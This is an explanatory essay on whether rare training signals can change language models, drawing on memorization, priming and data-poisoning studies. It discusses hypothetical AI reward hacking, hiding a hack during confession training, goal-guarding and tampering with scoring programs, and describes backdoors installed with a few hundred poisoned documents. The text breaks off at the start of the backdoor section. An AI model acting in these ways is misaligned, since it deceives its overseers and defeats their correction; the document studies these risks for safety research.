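# Few-example behavior change in large models and what it implies for rare training signals

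## Rare reward conflicts and the naive frequency estimate

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from so much data that any one example often hardly matters. But researchers have found models that learned a lasting behavior from a few hundred training texts among many millions, or that behaved differently on many kinds of questions after a short round of extra training on one narrow kind of material. Such changes are a practical concern for anyone protecting a model from tampering. They also bear on the more speculative question of what goals models end up with.

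Developers train models by rewarding them for doing well on fairly short tasks. This might produce a model that cares about what happens long after any task ends, and such a model could have reasons to behave well in training and differently later. Some training situations work against that outcome because caring about the distant future immediately reduces the model's reward. Those situations are probably uncommon. They can hardly make a difference if a model learns from each kind of experience in proportion to how often it occurs, but they might if it can learn a good deal from a few examples.

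### How training changes a model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by a team that included over 100 independent experts, learning consists of adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes. The standard procedure is gradient descent. The model makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong it was. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and the procedure moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

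Developers rarely do this one example at a time. They group examples into a batch and average the gradients:

θ_new = θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

Here θ stands for all the weights, B for the number of examples in the batch, g₁ to g_B for their gradients, and η (the learning rate) for the size of the step. The model has one exposure to an example each time that example contributes a term to such a step.

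One example in a batch of 1,000 may contribute more or less than a thousandth of the update to the model's weights, because the examples' gradients differ in size. When a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), the push on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it. A token the model rated at 99% gets a push of 0.01, while one it rated at 0.1% gets a push of 0.999, about a hundred times as much.

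In pretraining, a model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, all written by stronger models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, puts the first fine-tuning step in the recipe of the early ChatGPT period at roughly 10,000 examples. That is a tiny fraction of the number used in pretraining, yet this step turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. Lambert cautions that a few thousand samples can change a model substantially without improving it at harder tasks. Fine-tuning presumably has such a large effect partly because it comes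 last and its examples all push the same way. A signal's share of training therefore means little unless we know which stage it was measured in.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without being given the right answer, and a scoring program or another model assigns a reward to the attempt, called a rollout. Lambert reduces the update to the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the rollout more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the rollout was. That number is usually the advantage, which is how much better or worse the rollout scored than some average, often the average of several attempts at the same task. The update makes the behavior more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some widely used algorithms also stop increasing or decreasing a rollout's probability once it has changed by a set ratio within a batch,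 which limits how much a single very good or very bad rollout can change the model at once.

### Episodes, and goals that outlast them

Lambert uses "episode" to mean one prompt plus one completion, as is common in the field, but this is a bit loose for questions about goals. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines an episode more strictly as the span of time after an action over which training actively penalizes the model for not optimizing. In a six-month training run, no episode can last longer than six months, because no weight update depends on anything that happens after the run ends. Most episodes are far shorter, because a developer scores a rollout and updates the model, and the rollout's later consequences don't affect that update. In practice, an episode is the stretch of behavior whose reward developers use to update the model.

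A beyond-episode goal is a goal about outcomes after the episode ends. A model's goal horizon is how far into the future its goal extends.

A model's goals may cover a longer period than its training episodes. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that developers train to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins only within those ten minutes, or over all time. If both goals lead to the same play during the ten minutes, they earn the same reward and produce the same updates. Gradient descent would never push the model to care about later coins, and it would push against caring about them only if that reduced the number collected within the ten minutes.

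Carlsmith sees reasons to expect a goal limited to the episode and reasons to expect one that extends beyond it. Goals do not obviously come with time limits. A model that has learned to solve the math problem in front of it may still care whether the problem gets solved after its five minutes run out, and making it indifferent could take extra training. But training works against a long-term goal whenever that goal leads the model to give up reward on the episode. Carlsmith imagines the math solver spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem sometime in the next century. The letter earns no reward, so the update pushes against whatever produced it.

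Developers tend to use the word "episode" for any natural unit, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user, but the incentives from training may not stop at the same boundary, so it takes some care to find where an episode in the strict sense ends. Carlsmith describes a setup in which an agent, each day, either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent. If a day is an episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. Krueger and colleagues ran this test on simple agents in 2020. By Carlsmith's account, a plain policy-gradient method (the family behind the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms for language models) did teach agents to take the point, but some agents trained with a different method, Q-learning, gave the points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. This is mildly reassuring about language models, but Carlsmith admits to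 only hazily understanding why the methods differ, and recommends checking the details of each training process by experiment.

### Reward conflicts

A reward conflict occurs when pursuing a beyond-episode goal lowers reward on the current episode. The math solver's letter is one example. More realistic conflicts can arise when training episodes affect each other.

One safety technique trains models to confess. After a coding task, for example, the model gets a separate prompt asking how it did the work, and a separate reward for an honest answer. Suppose the model passed the coding task with a reward hack, a trick that earns the score without doing the job. If it cares only about the confession episode, it should admit the hack. If it also wants high scores on future tasks, it has a reason to hide the hack, because the developers would patch the loophole if they knew about it, but it would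 then lose the reward for honesty.

Suppose the model answers the confession prompt eight times. Six answers admit the hack and score 1, while two conceal it and score 0. The average score is 0.75, so each admission has an advantage of +0.25, each concealment has an advantage of −0.75, and the weights move toward admitting. If all eight answers conceal the hack, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. The same is true if all eight admit it, whatever goal lay behind the admissions. A conflict can therefore come up in training without changing the weights.

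Reward conflicts can also arise when several copies of a model work on one codebase, each with its own subtask and score. A copy that cares how the others do may stop to fix another copy's bug and do worse on its own subtask. A model might also spend part of an episode preparing for later ones, by tampering with the program that will score them or leaving hints for its successors. Even if this works, it takes effort away from the current task, and a monitor may catch it and reduce the reward.

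Much of today's reinforcement learning uses math problems and self-contained coding tasks, which keep episodes separate, so conflicts like these may be rare. Carlsmith raises the same possibility for the gold-coin model, whose all-time goal might survive because training offered few chances to trade coins now for coins later. Developers could create such chances and train against the wrong choice. However, a model that understands the process might make the right choice as a form of goal-guarding, behaving as training rewards so that training doesn't change its goals.

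### Share or count

Suppose a stage of training consists of T episodes, a fraction p of them contain a reward conflict, and each conflict moves the weights by an amount g toward a shorter goal horizon. The pushes add up to

total push = p × T × g

If the average episode moves the weights by about the same amount g in one direction or another, all the episodes together supply T × g of movement, and the conflicts' share of it is

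(p × T × g) / (T × g) = p

The naive frequency estimate equates a signal's influence with the share of training episodes that contain it. By this estimate, a signal present in one of 10,000 episodes accounts for about one ten-thousandth of what the model learns and can safely be ignored.

The same formula can also suggest that rare conflicts matter. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning on language models often goes through thousands or millions of batches. A run of 100,000 batches with 100 rollouts each has 10 million episodes. If one in 10,000 episodes contains a conflict, the run has a thousand conflicts, and a thousand corrections does not sound negligible.

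Whether the share or the count of conflicts is the better guide depends on the effect of the other 9,999 episodes in each 10,000. If they push the model toward longer horizons, the conflicts have to outweigh them, and the share is the better guide. If they are neutral, as in the gold-coin case where both goals earn the same reward, nothing cancels the conflicts, and a thousand small pushes could change the model a lot. Real training is probably somewhere in between, because other updates disturb the effect of each conflict before the next one occurs. Some setups also add a penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting point, though Lambert notes that this penalty has become less common in training for reasoning.

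The formula also treats g as fixed, but g varies. In next-token prediction, a surprising example changes the model much more than an expected one, so a rare signal could have more effect than its share of the data suggests. In reinforcement learning, however, a model that almost never conceals a hack produces almost no concealing rollouts for an update to penalize, so the signal fades well before the behavior reaches zero.

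A thousand updates add up only if they push the model in the same direction, which is far from clear. Penalizing a concealed hack might teach a model to care less about later episodes, or it might just as well teach it only to be candid when someone asks for a confession. Carlsmith points out that models may not measure time by the calendar at all while their goals form, so a model could learn to finish an assistant's task within 100 clicks without learning anything about next year. If "toward a shorter horizon" is not a single direction in the weights, even the count of conflicts overstates what they can do.

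Influence might therefore depend on a signal's share of training, the number of exposures, or how surprising each exposure is, and a signal might have no effect below some minimum. Eight cases from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning help distinguish these possibilities. To be included, a case needed at least a rough figure for how rare the signal was and some measurement of what the model did afterwards. Researchers publish striking effects more readily than null results, so the selection also includes cases where a rare signal taught a model almost nothing, or only a narrow exception. The eight cases measure things like how well a model predicts a sentence or how it answers an unrelated question. None measures a goal horizon, so anything they suggest about goals is an inference.

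## Memorizing text after seeing it once

The smallest training signal is a single example seen once, and *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (Howard and Whitaker, 2023) reported that a language model appeared to learn from just that. They fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice science questions for three epochs, or passes through the question set. Loss usually falls gradually, with no visible boundary between epochs, but theirs fell in steps. It dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 at the start of the second epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the start of the third, and hardly changed between those drops.

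In the first epoch, every question is new to the model when the training program computes its loss. By the second, the model has seen each question once. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer, as is standard, then losses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to probabilities of about 45%, 61% and 82%. Howard and Whitaker took the steps to mean that the model recognized individual questions after seeing them once.

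### Bug, optimizer or memory

They suspected a bug at first, because bugs had always been the cause of similar curves. Most people who reported the same pattern to them were using the same training library, but then a developer with a home-made training program saw it too. The pattern appeared in both full fine-tuning and LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights.

Howard and Whitaker ran a more informative check by varying the learning rate. They trained for two epochs with the questions in the same order, and in each epoch the learning rate rose over the first tenth of the data and then gradually fell. If the model remembers individual examples, its loss in the second epoch should be lowest on those it first trained on when the learning rate was high. The results roughly matched this prediction. In the second epoch, the loss stayed high on the opening batches, dropped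 sharply near the end of the first tenth, and rose again toward the end, where the learning rate had been low in the first epoch.

Whitaker got the same staircase-shaped curve when training Llama-2-7B, a public model, on 5,000 coding examples with a batch size of 8. Whitaker put the logs in a companion report, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?* A single pass over 15,000 examples, with the same number of updates but no repetition, gave a curve without sudden drops.

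Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, offer another explanation based on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Howard and Whitaker used the Adam optimizer, which keeps a running average of recent gradients (the momentum) and divides it by a running measure of their size. Liu and Ma trained small language models from scratch and saw the loss drop at the start of each epoch, then gradually rise. They got a similar loss curve from a toy problem made of 10,000 quadratic functions. The pattern nearly vanished when they stopped reshuffling the data between epochs. Reshuffling puts a few examples from the end of one epoch near the start of the next, while the momentum still reflects their gradients.

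This may sharpen some of the drops, but it can't fully explain them. Howard and Whitaker's learning-rate test involved no reshuffling, and the loss still followed the step sizes of the first epoch. The overlap between epochs is also tiny in Whitaker's replication. By Liu and Ma's formula, a batch from the end of one epoch and a batch from the start of the next share B²/N examples on average, where B is the batch size and N is the dataset size. With B = 8 and N = 5,000, that is 0.013 examples. Liu and Ma's own account also includes a sharp fall in each batch's loss when the model trains on it, which only appears in the loss curve an epoch later. This is fairly close to what Howard and Whitaker claimed.

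It is less clear why a model would learn so fast. Howard and Whitaker guess that pretraining leaves a model in a region where the loss changes smoothly with the weights, which would let Adam take big steps without overshooting.

### One passage in one batch

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) ran a harder test of whether a model could recite a passage after seeing it once during pretraining. They used Pythia (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023), a family of open models released with the training data in its original order and checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout training).

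Huang and colleagues started with the 2.8-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models after 80,000 training steps. They added one new passage to the next batch and continued training on ordinary data for a total of 200 steps. They used 16 passages from sources such as news sites and code repositories, all of which postdated Pythia's training data. Every ten steps, they prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from the passage and counted how many of the following tokens it got right before its first mistake. The model's score was the longest run of correct tokens.

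At a batch size of 128, the larger model's score peaked at about 12 tokens on average, which is less than a typical sentence. Smaller batches gave higher scores. The peak came 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because momentum keeps applying a gradient after its batch has passed. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each passage, the score was about 5 tokens for both models at every batch size, so the 12 tokens for ordinary text must partly reflect the model's general ability to predict what comes next.

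Even 12 is probably an overestimate for real pretraining. The learning rate was about twice Pythia's at that stage, and the sequences were 224 tokens long instead of 2,048, so each batch contained less other text. Huang and colleagues also restarted the optimizer, which they say gives the first few batches too much influence. They consider it extremely unlikely that a model with fewer than 6.9 billion weights could reproduce an arbitrary passage verbatim after one exposure at Pythia's actual batch size of 1,024. The largest current models are much bigger, and the experiment doesn't show where their limit lies.

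Models do sometimes recite text that appears to occur only once in their training data. Huang and colleagues estimated that 94% of the sequences the 6.9B model had memorized occurred at least once per five million training examples, and they read through the remaining 6% by hand. These fell into four groups:

| Kind of text | Share | Example | Why it looks memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Standard code for setting and returning a variable | The prompt already contains the part that varies |
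| Variation | 21% | A Bible verse with unusual spacing or numbering | A search for exact matches misses the other copies |
| Induction | 17% | A list of numbers in a regular order | The model continues the pattern |
| Composition | 8% | The full names of abbreviated liver enzymes | The model combines familiar pieces |

In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the text could already produce it. Reciting a text is therefore weak evidence that the model memorized it, unless an earlier checkpoint can't recite it.

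### Lower loss, recall, and behavior elsewhere

Howard and Whitaker measured loss, while Huang and colleagues measured recall, and a model can improve a great deal on one without improving on the other. Suppose an exposure raises the probability of a correct token from 0.1% to 1%. The loss on that token falls by 2.3, several times the size of the steps in Howard and Whitaker's curve, but a model that always picks the most likely token still won't pick this one. Reciting a passage also requires getting every token right, and a model that gets each one right with 90% probability has about a 0.5% chance of getting 50 in a row. In Huang and colleagues' longer experiments, which used many exposures, the loss fell faster on shuffled passages that the models memorized than on ordinary ones, but the models generally recited less of the shuffled text.

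A third thing to measure is whether the model also behaves differently on text other than the example. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) partly tested this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining OLMo, another open model family, and added short passages about invented things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. In one condition, the model was trained on each passage only once, in a batch of 2,048 sequences. They then tracked the probability the model gave to key phrases in sentences copied from the passage, in paraphrases, and in new sentences that required combining several of its facts.

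All three probabilities rose right after the exposure. The copied sentences gained most and the combinations least. Then the gains shrank, which Chang and colleagues expressed as the fraction still left at a later step:

fraction retained = (ℓ_later − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

ℓ is the log probability of the key phrase. The fraction fell along a power law, quickly at first and then more slowly. The first exposure to a passage also raised the probability more than later exposures did, as expected if surprising text produces larger gradients.

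So a single exposure can teach a model slightly more than a string of words. But these test sentences were all about the passage's subject. Priming, where a newly learned word appears in answers to unrelated questions, would be a much broader effect.

Howard and Whitaker did find one change on questions outside the training set. In the second epoch of their learning-rate test, the loss on held-out questions rose as the training loss plunged. They attributed this to overconfidence, since the loss formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. In a separate three-epoch run, the model's accuracy on held-out questions kept improving even while its loss on them rose. Memorization seems to have affected the model's confidence more than its choice of answers.

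### What a larger batch does to one example

The update rule averages the gradients in a batch, so it is possible to work out how much an example contributes to lowering its own loss. For a small step of plain gradient descent,

change in loss on example 1 ≈ −(η / B) × (g₁·g₁ + g₁·g₂ + … + g₁·g_B)

The symbols are the same as in the update rule, and the dot denotes the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. The first term, g₁·g₁, is the example's effect on its own loss. It always lowers that loss, but the factor 1/B makes it 128 times weaker at a batch size of 1,024 than at Whitaker's batch size of 8.

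Longer sequences dilute a passage further. In the Pythia experiment, a 224-token passage made up 1/128 of the largest batch. In a real Pythia batch of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, the same passage would be about 1/9,400 of the tokens, a share roughly 73 times smaller. The passage's effect on the model may shrink by less than that, because Adam rescales updates and developers often raise the learning rate along with the batch size.

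This partly reconciles the two results. Whitaker's staircase came from small batches, repeated data and a measure sensitive to slight changes, and a test of recitation with pretraining batches would miss most of that. Whitaker notes that others had suspected small batches of strengthening the effect, but hadn't tested it. Large batches don't dilute the effect completely, though, since Chang and colleagues could still see the effect of one passage in a batch of 2,048 sequences. They also found that larger batches slowed forgetting.

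Detecting the effect of seeing a text once generally requires comparing the model with its state just before the exposure. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for studying how models change during training, note that attempts to tell from a finished Pythia model whether a given text was in its training data barely beat guessing.

### Repetition, size and forgetting

The standard early measurements of recall come from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They prompted GPT-Neo models with the start of a training text and checked whether the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the share of texts it could complete by 19 percentage points. As a control, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, whose developers had trained it on different data. It completed about 6%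 of the texts, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of that 40% was real memorization. (Heavily repeated text was overrepresented in the sample, and the share for ordinary training text would be much lower.)

Recall also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 8 copies to 80 raised recall about as much as going from 80 to 800, and the models rarely reproduced text with only a few copies.

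These results leave open whether the number of copies matters in itself or only as a share of the data. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens and inserting the same texts up to 256 times. The models memorized a text better when it made up a larger share of the data, even with the number of copies held constant. For recall, at least, this favors the naive frequency estimate over a simple count. Forgetting is a likely reason, since a larger dataset puts more unrelated updates between one copy and the next. In separate *Hubble* runs, models could forget inserted text when later training no longer included it.

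Larger networks seem to memorize faster as well as memorize more. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small networks on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits each, which contain no patterns. Partway through, they replaced every string with a new one. The networks learned the new set faster than the first, and the largest single-layer network memorized some of the new strings after seeing them once, at a batch size of 256. Nguyen and colleagues think the network had learned a reusable way to tell strings apart from the earlier training, so it only had to learn the new strings' contents.

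A hundred random bits hold about as much information as six or seven random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so this is not far from Pythia's result with shuffled text. The networks also had nothing else to learn, and they had forgotten the old strings by the end of training on the new ones.

It is less clear whether a language model gets better at memorizing as training continues. Huang and colleagues found that later Pythia checkpoints recited longer passages after the same number of exposures, while Chang and colleagues saw no improvement between earlier and later OLMo checkpoints. Both results could be right if the improvement comes early and then levels off, since the latest checkpoint in the Pythia comparison had processed about 170 billion tokens, which is where the OLMo comparison began. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) found that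 a training example had its largest immediate effect on Pythia early in training. The larger steps of early training may explain why this differs from the result of Huang and colleagues, who used the same learning rate for every checkpoint.

Models need fewer exposures to memorize text during fine-tuning. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned models on up to 5,000 examples for as many as eight epochs, then tested whether they could recite 20 tokens from the training text. The share of examples memorized ranged from 12.2% for Pythia 2.8B to 25.7% for Llama 3 70B. Memorization rose steeply in the first few epochs, often before the model reached its best performance on held-out data. In the epoch before a model memorized an example, its output already partially overlapped with that example more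 than with others, so recall probably builds up before a strict test detects it.

Language models memorize some texts even though they are rare in the training data. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) examined the directions of Pythia's weight updates to find out why. They simulated an update on a text and compared it with the direction that would lower the loss on that text, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and negative for opposing directions. In the one-billion-weight model, it averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized texts with more than five copies, about 0.25 for memorized texts with five or fewer, and about 0.18 for texts the model had not memorized.

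Updates from other training data also tended to erase memorized texts that had many copies, so the model needed repetition to relearn what it kept losing. For the rare memorized texts, the other updates were nearly orthogonal to the updates that stored them, and so mostly left them intact.

The results of Eichin and colleagues do not show that rare text is generally safe from forgetting, because they selected 32 texts per group according to whether the finished model could recite them. Any rare text that later training had erased would not be among the memorized ones. Other updates also ran at nearly a right angle to the rare texts that the model failed to memorize, so a lack of interference is not enough for a text to be memorized. Although the researchers removed code and repetitive strings, some of their rare texts may have had near-copies that an exact count missed.

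A single exposure to a rare signal should at least slightly raise the probability of particular words. A change of policy, meaning a different way of acting across many situations, is a much larger effect, and none of these experiments produced one from a single exposure. Poisoned documents can install a hidden behavior during pretraining, but the known cases involve a few hundred documents that all teach the same response. If a single reward conflict had an effect of the size seen here, it would slightly change the probability of one kind of answer in one kind of situation, and later updates would probably undo most of that change.

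## A surprising sentence that spreads into unrelated answers

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) uses "priming", a term borrowed from psychology, for the spread of a newly learned word into answers where it doesn't belong. In experiments at Google DeepMind, a word spread further if the model had assigned it a low probability before training.

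### One odd text at a time

Sun and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, write most of a collection of 1,320 short texts, which they named Outlandish. Each text ends with one of 12 keywords:

| Theme | Keywords |
|---|---|
| Colors | mauve, vermilion, purple |
| Places | Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada |
| Jobs | nutritionist, electrician, teacher |
| Foods | ramen, haggis, spaghetti |

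Each keyword has 110 texts in 11 categories, ranging from true facts through dull stories and outright falsehoods to words in random order. The same word therefore appears in both expected and unexpected settings.

Sun and colleagues used a separate training run for each text. In each run, the text replaced one of the eight ordinary examples per batch, for 20 batches in a row during instruction fine-tuning and 40 during further pretraining on Wikipedia. The text made up an eighth of the data in those batches, so it was hardly a rare signal there.

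One of the texts makes strange claims about hurricanes and ends by associating joy with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as a color for sand, polluted water and human skin. It described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion".

Two scores measure what the model learned. Both divide the keyword's probability after training by its probability before:

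memorization score = P_after(keyword | original text) / P_before(keyword | original text)

priming score = average over test prompts of [P_after(keyword | prompt) / P_before(keyword | prompt)]

"Original text" here means everything before the keyword. The test prompts are openings on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is".

In an invented example, training raises the probability of "vermilion" at the end of the hurricane text from 0.00001 to 0.9, giving a memorization score of 90,000. The probability also rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 on the prompt about sand, a ratio of 200, and from 0.0002 to 0.01 on a prompt about water, a ratio of 50. The priming score is the average of these two ratios, 125. Even with that score, the model would still produce a different word at least 98% of the time on both prompts. The real effect was sometimes much stronger, and "vermilion" replaced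 answers the model had previously been confident in, such as gray for sand.

### The less expected the word, the further it spreads

Sun and colleagues took eight measurements before training, including the text's length, its readability, the model's overall loss on it and the probability the model gave the keyword. The keyword's probability predicted priming best. The lower it was, the more the word spread into answers to other prompts. Texts caused very little priming unless the keyword's probability was below about 1 in 1,000. The pattern held for Google's PaLM 2 and Gemma and for Meta's Llama, and in both kinds of training.

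All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test prompts, and so the same starting probabilities on those prompts. The differences in priming between those texts must therefore come from what the model learned, not just from the fact that an improbable word's probability can grow by a larger factor. That arithmetic is a fair objection to the memorization score, because its denominator is the predictor itself.

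The size of a single update doesn't explain the threshold either. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 already gets nearly the largest possible update, so a word at 1 in 100,000 can hardly get a larger one. But to reach 90%, the first word has to become 900 times as likely and the second 90,000 times, so the second should keep getting nearly the largest update for more exposures.

Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation, that priming is a by-product of the large change it takes to memorize a surprising text. They tracked memorization and priming scores over the first five updates. In PaLM 2, priming rose more when memorization did, but the two weren't coupled in Llama or Gemma. The relationship was also significantly different in FLAN, a fine-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM 2, so architecture can't be the whole reason for the difference. Sun and colleagues say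 they don't know the mechanism.

### Fewer and rarer exposures

The runs with gaps between exposures matter most for rare signals. Sun and colleagues showed a small PaLM 2 model the text as rarely as once every 50 batches, or one in 400 examples, and less probable keywords still caused more priming. When the text appeared once every 20 batches, or one in 160 examples, this pattern was already present after three exposures. Three exposures may still have spread each keyword much less than 20 exposures would have.

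Some of the same researchers had already tested even longer gaps, but with only five invented facts, and they measured memory instead of priming. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) inserted facts that contradict common knowledge, in many phrasings, while fine-tuning an older PaLM model. With one presentation every 1,200 batches, the model eventually predicted the keywords perfectly. After ten presentations in a row, it still remembered some of the keywords 10,000 updates later.

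This is much better retention than Chang and colleagues' pretraining results would suggest, but most of the PaLM experiments used batches of only two examples, so an inserted fact made up half of the update. In Chang and colleagues' batches, it made up about one part in 2,000.

In the 2024 experiments, facts that contradicted common knowledge lasted longer and caused more priming than either ordinary sentences with the same keywords or jumbled versions of the same facts. Jumbled text is also very surprising, so low probability alone doesn't explain the effects. Perhaps the surprising word also has to be part of a sentence that makes sense.

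### How far the word spreads

Priming mostly stayed within a theme. A text about vermilion affected answers to prompts about colors much more than answers to prompts about countries or jobs, though it still had some effect on those. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on two texts with different themes at once, each caused as much priming as it did alone. The link between surprise and priming was much weaker when they put a text in the prompt instead of training on it, so the pattern seems to depend on the change to the weights.

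Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, offer a possible explanation for the limit between themes. They taught a model which countries made-up places were in, then tested it on real places it had known before the training. After learning that "Bergadena" is in Greece, for example, the model made mistakes about real cities like Milan. With 10,000 made-up places, accuracy on the real ones fell by 10.3 percentage points if the new names resembled real names, but by only 2.1 points if they were random codes. Names that were part code and part real-sounding had effects in between.

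In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified model of memory, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by roughly

change in score = push toward that answer × overlap between the two subjects

The overlap is the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two subjects. If priming works the same way, a surprising word would change the network more over repeated exposures, and a shared theme would provide the overlap. This is only a possible explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues measured how many old facts the model lost, and a model can lose a fact without answering with the new word.

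### Two ways to reduce priming

If a word spreads because it is improbable, making it more probable should reduce the spread. Sun and colleagues tested this by having Gemini rewrite texts so that an explanation leads up to the keyword. One text claims that ripe bananas are vermilion. The new version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, which makes "vermilion" much less surprising. They rewrote the four texts that caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still memorized the original claim.

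Because these were the most extreme texts, some of the improvement might have come from chance. But rewording the texts or spelling out the consequences of their claims helped less, which suggests that the intermediate steps made a real difference. A bigger problem is that the priming score counts only the keyword, so it would miss a change if the model began to describe sand as red-orange instead of vermilion.

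The other method changes the model rather than the text. At the end of a run, Sun and colleagues undid the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. This reduced the priming score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Memorization stayed largely intact, and PaLM 2 was no worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

The finding was accidental. Researchers already knew that keeping only the largest changes to a model's weights is often enough to preserve what it learned, and keeping the largest 15% preserved both memorization and priming. But when they kept the next 15% instead, priming fell. Nobody has explained why the largest changes matter so much more for priming than for memorization. A model can memorize a sentence with or without much spread into unrelated answers, so testing how well it learned a rare example won't show how much else changed.

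Diluting the training data with ordinary text may also help. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models fine-tuned on documents about a made-up fact sometimes mentioned it where the original model would not have. They did so less when the training data included an equal amount of ordinary web text. Dilution is not a complete remedy, though, since the spread occurred in the main Outlandish runs even with seven of every eight examples being ordinary.

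### Surprising words and failed plans

The Outlandish results suggest that surprise can increase the effect of each exposure, at least on how far a word spreads, which a naive estimate based on frequency would miss. This matters for rare signals, which are often surprising because a model has had little chance to learn to expect them.

Rare reward conflicts may not have the same outsized effect, even though the lost reward is, in a sense, a surprise. The surprising words in Outlandish came from outside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces the words itself, and it mostly produces words it considers likely.

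Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuning texts written by a stronger model with the trained model's own rollouts. The fine-tuning texts contained many more words to which the trained model assigned a low probability while confidently predicting a different word. Leaving such words out of the fine-tuning loss almost completely preserved the model's general abilities, so they seem to cause much of the side effect of fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, likewise found that reinforcement learning disturbed a model's other abilities less than fine-tuning did for the same gain on a new task. They attribute this to training on the model's own outputs.

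Improbable tokens still have a large effect in reinforcement learning when they occur. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed that in this setting too, a token's gradient shrinks as its probability rises, and that the gradient is multiplied by the advantage. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the gradient from tokens with a probability below 20% was about eight times as large as that from tokens above 80%.

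However, a plan can fail without containing a single improbable word. Suppose the math solver from Carlsmith's example writes its letter to the world in 200 tokens, each with a probability of 95%. The push on each token is only 0.05 times the advantage, even though the probability of that exact letter is 0.95 to the power of 200, or about 1 in 28,500. The unexpected part of the failure is the low reward, which affects the update through the advantage. A rare failure among many successes can have a large advantage, but that is a different effect from the one in Outlandish.

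The direction of the update also differs. Training on the hurricane text makes "vermilion" more likely, which is why the word can turn up in other answers. A penalty makes the words of the failed plan less likely, and most of the probability they lose goes to words the model already favored. The penalty might still spread by making the model less likely to try similar plans elsewhere. The Outlandish experiments don't show whether it would, because they tracked only words that training had made more likely.

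## Backdoors from 250 poisoned documents

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. An attacker might install one by publishing poisoned documents, which teach the behavior, where a developer's web crawler will collect them. Backdoors are also useful for studying rare signals. Ordinary text doesn't teach the behavior, so if a model shows it, the poisoned documents are almost certainly the cause, and researchers know exactly how many there were.

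Earlier work measured the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data was enough to install several kinds of backdoor. But developers train larger models on more text, often about 20 tokens per parameter (weight) in research models. At that ratio, 0.1% of the data is 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, or about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and 260 million tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 155,000 documents. If a backdoor requires a fixed percentage of the data, large models should be much harder to poison.

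Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a simple backdoor hardly changed with the size of the model.

### Seventy-two models

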